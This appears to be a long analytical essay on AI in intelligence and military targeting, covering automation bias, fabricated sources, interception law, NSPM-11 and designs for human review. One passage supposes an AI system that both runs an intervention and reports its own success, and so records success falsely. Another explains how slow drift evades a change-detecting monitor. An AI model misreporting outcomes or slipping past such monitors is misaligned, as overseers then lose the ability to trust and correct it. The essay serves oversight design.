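In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) propose replacing the intelligence cycle with a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. One of the three is a retired CIA officer and the other two work on the agency's digital strategy. They describe three phases. In the first, AI automates repetitive work and people verify what it produces. In the second, AI becomes a collaborator that combines many kinds of data and creates new data to fill gaps. In the third, it monitors world events and "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior". People concentrate on oversight, ethics, strategy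 and final decisions. Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on substantial advances in AI.

The article improves on the old cycle by including the opponent. A service that tries something small, watches the reaction and adapts is doing what the British did with Garbo, perhaps in less than two days. But the British had gaps between the steps, during which the Air Ministry struck out sentences and the Twenty Committee met. If all the steps run at once, someone has to design the pauses. The article also recommends that small teams act without referring decisions upwards. A team could then fully control its own intervention without knowing that another team's was pushing the same opponent towards a crisis.

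Creating data to fill gaps is the riskiest part of the second phase. If a satellite did not pass over a port on Tuesday, a model can estimate how many ships were there from Monday's and Wednesday's data. The estimate may be good, but it is not based on any observation from Tuesday, and an opponent who knows the satellite's orbit would move the ships that day. The figure needs to be labeled as an estimate, or any program that uses it later will treat it as an observation that nothing happened.

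Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that the plan blurs the line between analysing events and pressing for a policy or an operation. The Abwehr's history supports this objection. Its controllers both ran agents and judged their reports, which gave them an incentive to believe their agents were doing well. A system that tries to change an opponent's behaviour and also reports whether it has changed is in a similar position, especially if its designers reward it for success. If an opponent cancels an exercise a week after an intervention, the system may record a success even if the cause was bad weather, or the opponent had noticed the intervention and was pretending to respond. A separate team that doesn't know about the intervention should judge why the exercise was cancelled.

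The other article, *AI and Expertise*, is an essay by a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name William Martin. Martin defines intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they have an intelligence service observe for them and interpret what it finds. The service is supposed to reduce their uncertainty and give them an advantage over competitors.

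The definition helps to distinguish automated collection from automated interpretation, which the phrase "no human hands" conflates. Satellites already collect images without a person present, and few people object. When one program identifies the object in an image and another writes that a unit is preparing to move, the service is delegating interpretation as well. A president who relies on a human analyst can at least ask how the analyst knows and what would change the analyst's mind. A program can also answer such questions fluently, but its answer may not describe how it reached the conclusion, so someone at the agency has to be able to trace the evidence and take responsibility for the report.

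Much of that evidence disappears even when people write the reports. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief, proposes keeping rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources in a searchable log, because AI makes it practical to record every step. A log would make later review much easier, but staff might still not read it, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 emails. Edmondson writes in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms which reward speed and easily read results make restraint harder to sustain, though this rarely causes an immediate error. An agency that only counts errors could therefore miss the loss of restraint for years.

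Another article in the series, *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), goes further and argues that AI cannot think, partly because a language model will generate that answer when asked. This is poor evidence, since a model's description of itself depends on how its developers trained it. The article's list of what analysts do is more useful because it includes bringing out dissent. Two London officers complained about RYaN, but ten copies of one model are unlikely to produce a complaint unless someone assigns one of them to argue the other side.

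### Inventing a source

Human sources have always been able to make things up, but few could keep a false story consistent for long. Mulligan explains how a language model makes this easier. A source could install a model on a private computer, give it colleagues' names, the organisation's structure and past reports, and have it write new reports to match. Given notes on the case officer's personality and usual questions, the model could also make the story more persuasive. Someone with a plausible job title but no secrets could do the same for money. Forging convincing photographs and documents no longer requires an intelligence service's help.

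Software is good at comparing a new report with everything the source has said before and finding contradictions, but a fabricator can run the same comparison before the meeting and remove them. A better check is to ask the source something that the service already knows from elsewhere and that the fabricator's model could not guess, such as which entrance to the ministry was closed last week. The case officer has to choose such questions carefully, because each one may reveal what else the service can see.

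Intercepted conversations have a similar weakness. Mulligan imagines a country whose counterintelligence service generates ten fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting. If there were 20 real calls a day, there would be 200 fakes, and only 9 per cent of the total would be genuine. A filter that removed nine fakes in ten and kept every real call would still leave 20 of each. Mulligan proposes combining two kinds of collection. Interception provides the words of a call, and an agent in the ministry who doesn't know what was said might still know that the call really took place.

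Asking an agent to confirm intercepted calls would work for the few that matter most, but an agent cannot confirm 40 calls a day. Asking about a particular call also tells the agent that someone recorded it. If the agent is working for the other side, the opponent learns which calls the service intercepted and can then confirm the fake ones as genuine.

Mulligan argues that idiosyncratic human judgement can break the stalemate between spy and counterspy, but that argument concerns a different problem, how to choose meeting places and routes for detecting surveillance. Choosing at random among acceptable sites would also make an officer harder to predict, possibly more than human judgement would, because people fall into patterns when they try to be unpredictable. The officer's advantage is more likely to be local knowledge that neither program has, such as knowing that the caretaker leaves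 a side door open on Thursdays.

The argument for unpredictability does not carry over directly to reports. An officer on the street benefits from being hard to predict, but an analyst's unusual conclusion is often just a mistake. Unpredictable checking can be useful, though. An opponent who learns that a pipeline accepts any claim with three confirmations will supply three. It is harder to prepare for an analyst who sometimes asks for the original recording, or removes one source to see whether the conclusion still holds.

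### One source counted three times

Suppose an analysis program starts with a 10 per cent probability that an opponent is about to move a missile brigade. The odds are then 1 to 9. A report arrives that would be four times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false, for example because such reports appear 80 per cent of the time before a real move and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. It multiplies the odds by four. Three independent reports of this quality multiply them by 64:

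1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, or a probability of 64/73 ≈ 88 per cent

If all three repeat one source, the second and third add nothing:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or a probability of 4/13 ≈ 31 per cent

A pipeline that alerts a minister at 80 per cent would send an alert in the first case but not in the second. An opponent who planted the source could trigger the alert with one convincing lie repeated through two channels. The 31 per cent estimate is right for someone who has discovered the repetition but still thinks the source may be honest. Anyone who knows that the opponent planted the source should return to 10 per cent or lower, since opponents seldom try to publicise a real move.

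Usually nobody is sure whether the reports share a source, and even a small chance that they do makes them much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all three are copies. If the claim is true, the chance of receiving three such reports is 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.54. If it is false, the chance is 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.027. The reports then multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 20 instead of 64, and its probability is 69 per cent. With an even chance that they are copies, it falls to 41 per cent. The effect is this large because three independent sources are rarely all wrong together, while a single source is wrong more often and its copies repeat the error.

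People have made this mistake without machines. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims about mobile biological weapons plants were lies. The presidential commission that investigated the failure found in 2005 that one supposed confirmation came from another fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a warning about that source but had not withdrawn the report.

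An automated pipeline can make copies of the same claim harder to recognise. If one program translates the source's claim, another summarises it, and an ally's program reports it but leaves out the source's identity to protect them, the three texts may not share a sentence. Services could give each original source a code that shows when two reports have the same origin without revealing who the source is, but allies would have to agree on the scheme and trust each other with it. Until then, an analyst who knows someone at the allied service can ask whether the reports share a source.

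The readers may not be independent either. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of an "algorithmic monoculture" in which people who share a model lose the variety of thinking that might have revealed its blind spots. The paper argues this but does not test it by experiment. If three agencies ask the same model about the same planted document, their agreement should count about as much as one agency's opinion. The Cipher Brief's *The Next Battlefield Is Perception, Not Territory* calls for routine adversarial review, in which a team tries to show that the inputs are false. This would help most if the team used a different model and collected its own intelligence.

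### How people treat a machine's advice

All these checks assume that a person who sees a machine's conclusion will question it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

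The participants were members of the public, so the result applies more directly to people who read intelligence reports than to the trained analysts who write them. A minister who has used a chatbot and heard a briefing on AI may belong to the most trusting group. The experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it cannot show whether a short training course would move staff into that group too, which would be worth testing.

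In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than chance. They had little besides the robot's opinion to rely on because they could no longer see the images, so an analyst who can reopen the picture should do better.

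Specialists seem to resist wrong advice from a machine more than other people do. In a 2025 study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in images of tissue. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases they dropped a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The study had too few participants to give precise figures.

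Adding a person can also worsen a good machine's results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 analysis and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help where people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone did better. An agency might conclude that it should remove the analyst wherever its detector scores better than the analyst on a test.

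That conclusion would be right when errors come from causes such as clouds, but wrong when an opponent is trying to deceive the machine. Test accuracy is an average over ordinary cases, while a deceiver looks for cases in which the machine fails. If a detector is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer 85 per cent, overruling the detector will usually be a mistake. But if an opponent has found a kind of decoy that always fools the detector, the 95 per cent figure doesn't apply to that decoy, and the reviewer is the only defence. To keep reviewers alert, an agency could insert known false reports into the flow and measure how many they catch, provided that it removes them before anyone acts on them.

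### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the best-known report of reviewers approving a machine's output, an investigation of the war in Gaza for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, a system called Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army gave officers broad permission to treat Lavender's list as if it were a human decision.

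One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The officer felt like a stamp of approval. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. Sources also said the system could mark police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. Analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and in the army's own rules.

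The two accounts partly concern different things, since the army can require independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The army's reply does not include figures on how long examinations took or how often analysts rejected a name. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the 90 per cent figure or tell how many strikes relied on Lavender alone. The investigation is strong evidence that some officers treated the system's output as a decision, but weaker evidence of how common this was.

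If the 90 per cent figure was right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants by the army's own definition. The army could estimate roughly how many such errors there were from the sample, but could not tell which names were wrong. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take 206 hours. At an hour a name, 50 officers working eight-hour days would need about three months. One of Abraham's sources said the army did not want to invest that manpower and time in a junior militant, but none described such a review as impossible.

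American targeting has since become faster as well. According to The Cipher Brief, AI combined targeting data for strikes on roughly 13,000 targets during a 38-day air campaign against Iran. That is about 340 a day, so 43 people working eight-hour shifts could have spent an hour on each. But they could not have spent an hour on a launcher that was about to move. Commanders most want a quick answer in such cases, and an opponent has the most reason to place a decoy. In June 2026, according to Insurance Journal, the Pentagon revised its principles to envision AI starting an action while a person monitors it. Previously, people had taken the first step.

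## Interception law and the US memorandum of June 2026

Bulk interception means copying large flows of communications, for example from an undersea cable, and searching them for the few that matter. Nobody could read them all, so computers discard most of them before an analyst sees any. Judges and officials therefore had to decide, long before intelligence services had language models, where people must review a machine's work. The European Court of Human Rights has required checks on bulk interception from the first authorisation through to a review afterwards. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, makes commanders and agency heads accountable for using AI lawfully but does not require a person to review each output.

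### Checks at every stage

In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on complaints that campaign groups, journalists and others had brought against Britain after Edward Snowden's leaks. Its judgment, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, allows states to intercept in bulk but requires "end-to-end safeguards", because the intrusion into private life grows as the material moves through the process. An intelligence service first chooses cables and copies their traffic. Its computers then compare the traffic with selectors, which are search terms such as an email address or a combination of features. Analysts examine some of the matches, and the service keeps, uses and shares what they find.

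Someone independent of the government, though not necessarily a judge, must authorise the operation at the outset, when the service defines its purpose and scope. In Britain a minister had signed the warrants, and ministers are among the people who want the intelligence. Parliament had partly dealt with this before the judgment through the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a judicial commissioner to approve the minister's decision.

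The authorisation must also cover the search terms, or selectors. The judges accepted that a warrant could not list every selector, because a service uses many and changes them often, but it must at least identify the types. If a selector is linked to a particular person, the service must record why it needs that selector, and someone else in the organisation must verify the reason before anyone uses it. Britain had neither safeguard. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges found unanimously that the regime had violated the right to private life. Voorhoof (2021), in *Case Law Strasbourg Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, adds that it had violated journalists' right to protect their sources.

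At the examination stage, an analyst at GCHQ, Britain's interception agency, had to write down why opening the material was necessary and proportionate. Afterwards, an independent body has to supervise what the service did, and people who suspect that it intercepted their messages need somewhere to complain. The judges were largely satisfied with Britain's complaints process, because its Investigatory Powers Tribunal heard complaints from people who could not prove that their messages had been intercepted.

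These checks are practical because a few human decisions control a large number of messages. Suppose a service copies 100 million messages a day, its selectors match 50,000, and analysts open 1,000. The independent body makes one decision that covers several months. Managers approve perhaps a few dozen new personal selectors a day. Analysts justify opening each of the 1,000 messages, and no one has to review the other 99,999,000.

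The checks protect the people whose messages a service intercepts, but do little to protect the service from deception. An opponent may have staged the conversation even if the warrant is lawful, the selectors are well chosen and the analyst's reasons are sound. An analyst who opens a message might notice that it was staged, but the law requires the analyst to justify opening it, not to check whether it is genuine.

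### When information counts as "collected"

The US Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has rules to protect information about US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents. Many of those protections begin when an intelligence agency has "collected" the information, so much has depended on the meaning of that word.

Under the Defense Department's 1982 rules, information counted as collected only when an employee had received it for use in official duties and had taken some step that showed an intention to use or keep it. The Intercept's *New Intel Doc* (2014) quotes an employee handbook, obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that explained how this differed from the ordinary meaning. The department could therefore store millions of messages on a computer without having collected any of them by its own definition. In C4ISRNET's *4 major changes coming to DoD intel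 policy* (2016), an official said that agencies could hold information indefinitely under this wording as long as they did not analyse it.

The difference caused a public dispute in 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered that it did not do so wittingly. Snowden's documents then showed that the agency was storing records of Americans' phone calls on a huge scale. In one of several explanations, Clapper compared the store to a library and said collecting meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it.

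Under the definition the Department of Defense adopted in 2016, information counts as collected when it is received (Department of Defense, 2016). According to Lawfare, the protections therefore cover even information about Americans that an agency acquires incidentally, and the time limit for deciding whether to keep it starts immediately. That limit is generally five years, but can be 25 if the target was abroad. Separate rules for signals intelligence, some of them classified, remained in effect (Department of Defense, 2016), so the new definition did not settle every question about the NSA.

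Suppose a computer intercepts an American's email today and an analyst first opens it in three years. Under the 1982 rule, the email is collected when the analyst opens it, but under the 2016 rule it is collected today. If a language model reads the email tonight and no employee ever receives it, it would never count as collected under the 1982 definition. The 2016 definition is better suited to automated analysis because it does not depend on a human reader.

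However, it has an exception for information that only momentarily passes through an agency's computer. This is sensible for a machine that just forwards traffic. But a language model could read an American's message in a second, note that the sender seems to be planning a trip to meet a foreign official, and delete the message. The agency would have kept a conclusion about the sender but could argue that it never collected the message. A lawyer could reply that the note is itself information the agency has acquired about that person. That seems the better reading, but the exception dates from a time when computers could seldom understand a message as it passed through.

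### If nobody reads the messages

Richard Posner, a US federal judge, wrote in 2005 that a computer's initial sifting of data does not invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being, and that sifting keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. This argument is persuasive when the computer only discards messages, but less so when it draws conclusions, because officials can act on them. If border guards stop someone because a program misread a joke, that person suffers the same harm as if an analyst had misread it.

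The Strasbourg judges took a view closer to the second. They held that merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with the right to privacy, and that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards. European law therefore covers interception even if no person examines the result, but some of the safeguards were designed for human readers. The British act that the Court considered restricted what could be "read, looked at or listened to" by people with access. Requiring analysts to write down a reason works partly by making them hesitate, but it may not slow a model that could write 50,000 plausible reasons overnight.

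Authorisation at the outset would work much as before. Approving personal selectors would work only while people choose the selectors. If a program proposed 10,000 new selectors a day, checking them would take dozens of full-time reviewers. The service could have a second program do the checking, but the judges wanted separate and objective verification, which a second copy of the same model would hardly provide. Reviewers can still audit the pipeline afterwards if it records which messages the model read and what it concluded.

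A model also lets an officer search without a conventional selector, for example by asking it to find people in a ministry who seem to be in debt and unhappy at work. Like a selector, the request determines whose messages reach an officer, so there is a good case for approving it in the same way. A service might answer that the warrant already covers any method of searching the stored traffic. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the judgment because the Court no longer treats access to data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. That could make it easier to present a new way of reading old data as part of an existing operation.

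Privacy International, one of the groups that brought the case against Britain, published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* on 3 November 2026. It concludes that British intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets, and that they do so with few guardrails. An accompanying report finds that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. Privacy International wants clearer limits and some bans, especially on automated decisions.

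Privacy International acknowledges that it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what AI tools can do. Some uses are well supported, since the heads of the CIA and of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important information in large amounts of data. The evidence for profiling and sentiment analysis is weaker. The findings about the law are more reliable because the statutes are public. However, "few guardrails" understates the legal limits, as agencies still need warrants before they intercept anything. Guardrails are mainly missing on what agencies may do with the data afterwards. The group's published summary does not include a reply from the agencies.

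### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) aims mainly to speed up the use of AI by the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments that work on national security. It also requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each term.

The White House defines controllability as being able to monitor how a system runs and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed". This describes a person on or over the loop. The definition sets no time limit for the correction and leaves open who should monitor the system. It could cover both an operator who stops a bad command before it runs and an official who learns of the damage a month later and changes a setting. Under a generous reading, Knight Capital's system was controllable even while it lost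 more than $460 million, because staff could watch their positions grow and eventually stopped the program.

Outcomes are also harder to monitor in intelligence than in trading. Knight could see its losses the same morning, but an intelligence service that believes a planted document may see no sign of its mistake.

An audit published in October 2026 suggests that some projects may not meet even the generous reading. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at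 an early stage. But the office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

The memorandum makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but only for following the rules it sets out earlier against censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for respecting Americans' constitutional rights and privacy. An agency head would have to answer under this clause if a program spied unlawfully on Americans. The clause does not obviously cover a program that wrongly reported a foreign mobilisation, although the ordinary chain of command would still apply. Holding senior officials accountable also does not ensure that someone lower down has the time and authority to stop a bad report.

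Under another clause, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that government personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause came after a dispute with Anthropic. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company because it refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

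There are good reasons for this clause. A commander should not lose a system mid-battle because a supplier disapproves, and an opponent who broke into the supplier could use the same off switch. Requiring approval for changes might also have limited the damage from an update like CrowdStrike's in July 2024, which crashed millions of computers before anyone outside the company had examined it. But the clause also stops the supplier from acting as a second overseer. Anthropic ended the 2025 espionage campaign by closing the operators' accounts, and the clause takes that kind of power away from companies serving US agencies. An agency therefore needs its own kill switch and staff who know when to use it, but the memorandum doesn't explicitly require either.

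Companies have a strong incentive to comply because agencies are to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions lasting up to a year. Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

The phrase "human oversight" appears only once in NSPM-11, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. No clause requires a person to review each output, which is reasonable because such a requirement would be unworkable for a pipeline with 10,000 outputs a day. The public text also does not identify any outputs that do need a person's review, which is a bigger weakness.

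### The framework it replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with its associated guidance. The most detailed part of that guidance was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which sorted uses of AI by risk, banning some and attaching conditions to others that it classed as "high-impact".

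| Subject | 2024 framework | Public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports based solely on AI | Banned unless a warning makes this clear to the reader | No specific rule |
| AI as the sole means of producing finished analysis | Presumed high-impact, so extra safeguards apply | No specific rule |
| Human oversight | Appropriate oversight of high-impact uses, with clear accountability | Ability to monitor a system and correct it |
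| Automation bias | Agencies must work to reduce it | Training on AI's limitations |
| The president's decisions on using nuclear weapons | A human must stay in the loop for critical actions | No specific rule |

The rule on reports required only a warning, so an agency could still send out analysis that nobody had checked. The label that NGA puts on its machine-generated reports would probably have been enough. Because of the word "solely", an agency could also argue that a machine's report no longer needed a warning once an analyst had spent 20 seconds on it and corrected a date, even if the analyst had not examined the evidence. A reader might then trust that report more than a labelled one that was just as likely to be wrong.

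The conditions for high-impact uses were more valuable. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators. Where practicable, people who had not helped to develop the system had to evaluate it. High-impact uses included classifying someone as a terrorist or another national security threat where this could affect the person's safety or liberty. They also included malicious software that could spread or rewrite itself without human oversight in a way that risked unintended effects. This category might have covered some of the agents that Army Cyber Command wants for attacks.

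An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these conditions for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the condition would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department within three days, and the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had to publish the number of waivers each year. The public would have known how often agencies made exceptions, but not what the exceptions were for.

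The ACLU said in 2024 that the framework imposed "few substantive safeguards" and largely let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce risks, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Just Security pointed out that the memorandum behind the framework did not require agencies to report anything to Congress. An agency's own officials approved both the system and the exceptions, so even the stricter American policy lacked the independent authorisation that the European judges considered essential for interception.

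### Two overdue policies

NSPM-11 left many details to other documents. The defence secretary was to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director were to issue a policy by the same date on AI in national security systems, which include intelligence agencies' computers. Neither document appears to have become public by early December. A classified annex was also due on 3 September, so classified rules about reviewing intelligence reports may exist.

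The January 2023 version of the directive is therefore still the latest public version. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it covers neither the software the Army wants for defending its networks nor agents that attack other networks. It also has little bearing on a program that only writes reports, even if an officer orders a strike based on a report.

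CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing part of that gap by treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's tests and approvals would then apply at the step where a decoy is most likely to deceive the machine. Officials would still have to decide where such a system begins, since a satellite program that counts bombers may supply both a peacetime report and a list of targets. Tan recommends a more modest update and warns that people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, which could lead to dangerous mistakes in deployment. An operator might believe that someone else has to approve an action when that person can only interrupt it.

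In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Officials may have missed the deadline because they are taking more care, but the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons without waiting for the new rules. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November order for the command to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent's list of deadlines includes nominating a commander and consulting Congress, but not revising the directive.

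The policy on national security systems could matter more for intelligence work. NSPM-11 requires the policy's drafters to follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and those rules require human oversight of high-impact AI. The new policy could therefore restore some of what the 2024 framework contained, unless the drafters decide that civilian oversight is inappropriate for secret work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out how the committee responsible for the policy is organised. It also makes the NSA's director the national manager for these systems, which include the computers that process the communications the NSA intercepts.

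### The case for speed and the case for limits

Supporters of NSPM-11 think that the earlier rules did more harm than good. The memorandum says that previous administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy and made the military dependent on single suppliers. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* presents the memorandum as part of a race among governments for technological advantage. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

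Slow approval does harm. If a tool that finds planted documents waits a year for permission, analysts will go on believing some of those documents. But the case for faster approval is much stronger for a tool that helps a person than for one that acts alone, because the person has a chance to catch the tool's mistakes. NSPM-11 speeds up approval of both without distinguishing between them.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change more neutrally, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. EPIC is right that specific protections disappeared, including the warning on reports based solely on AI, but its criticism would be weaker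 if the overdue policies restored them.

Congress could set limits that the executive branch cannot remove by itself. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate committee approved proposed rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026. Committee approval does not make them law, but if Congress enacted them, they would be harder to undo than executive policy. The 2024 framework lasted less than 20 months before a new president replaced it, and a defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote, including when a crisis makes its limits inconvenient.

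## Proposals for where to place human review

NSPM-11 leaves agencies to decide which outputs a person should review, if any. Agencies could authorise a machine's actions in advance, delay the most dangerous ones, check a sample afterwards, or have other AI systems monitor the machine. All of these proposals assume that people cannot approve everything. Some writers argue that a service that insists on human review will lose to an opponent that does without it.

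### Action envelopes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes that an accountable person set limits on a machine's actions in advance, called an action envelope, and that people later audit a sample of its actions within those limits. The machine needs approval for any action outside the envelope, and if such an action cannot wait for approval, the machine may not take it. The paper is about software security and reports no experiment, but its rules for setting the envelope could apply to other pipelines.

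Ghanem sorts actions by five properties: how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an opponent can shape the inputs. Reversibility matters most. A machine may rank alerts unsupervised, since ranking changes nothing on the network. It may block an address if the block expires automatically and a person can veto it. A person should approve disconnecting an important server when there is no tested way to restore it. Where an opponent may have shaped the data and no independent check exists, the machine should only advise. Only a person may change the envelope.

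Much intelligence work falls into the last two groups. An opponent shapes many of the inputs, and there is often no second source to check them against, so a program that interprets intercepted messages should only advise, however fast it is. Sorting those messages for analysts is less risky, as long as the service keeps the messages ranked lowest. Planting a false document needs approval every time, because nobody can take it back once the opponent has read it.

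A fixed safety envelope may stop fitting when conditions change. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) compares several ways of setting limits. Engineers can prove that a limit for a self-driving car is safe because physics determines the gap the car needs. If two cars travel at 30 metres a second and brake equally hard, a rear car that takes half a second to react needs a gap of 15 metres. There is no such formula for what an opponent will believe. A circuit breaker doesn't require that knowledge, but it gives much weaker protection.

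Manheim's dynamic safety envelope is a compromise in which software looks for changes in the pattern of events. When it finds one, the system either stops running or ignores the new data until people have reviewed it. They can then adjust the limits at their own pace. Manheim's example is a program that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An opponent might write messages that teach it to ban innocent users, but a sudden change in how the fake accounts behave would pause the program. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018.

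An opponent could get past a change detector by moving slowly. Suppose the detector compares each day's traffic with the previous day's and stops the program if the volume has changed by 5 per cent. An opponent who adds 1 per cent a day never triggers it, and after 100 days the volume is 2.7 times what it was. Also comparing each day's traffic with a fixed starting point would catch this on the fifth day, but it would cause more false stops because ordinary traffic changes over the months too.

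Envelopes also make responsibility harder to assign. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that authority moves to the people who design and authorise a system, while those closer to the action defer to it because it seems reliable. If the system then does something terrible within its limits, the operator can blame the envelope, the designer can point to the commander who signed it, and the commander can say that nobody foresaw the case. Ghanem proposes naming one owner, independent of the team that runs the models, who answers for the results, and recording who approved each widening of the envelope. This settles who is responsible but does not help that person foresee what everyone else missed, so the envelope should start narrow and limit the total number of actions as well as each action.

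### Deliberate delay

For some actions, the pipeline should prepare the action, notify a person and wait a set time before carrying it out. During that time, new evidence might arrive and someone could cancel the action.

A near miss in 2026 shows how a delay before acting can let people catch an error. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN report, US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had misidentified the cargo. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence, and that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. CNN relied on four anonymous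 sources, so the details may be wrong. Officials had time to find the mistake because boarding a ship takes preparation, though nobody seems to have designed this delay. They would have had no such time if a pipeline could have disabled the ship's navigation within a second of receiving the same intelligence.

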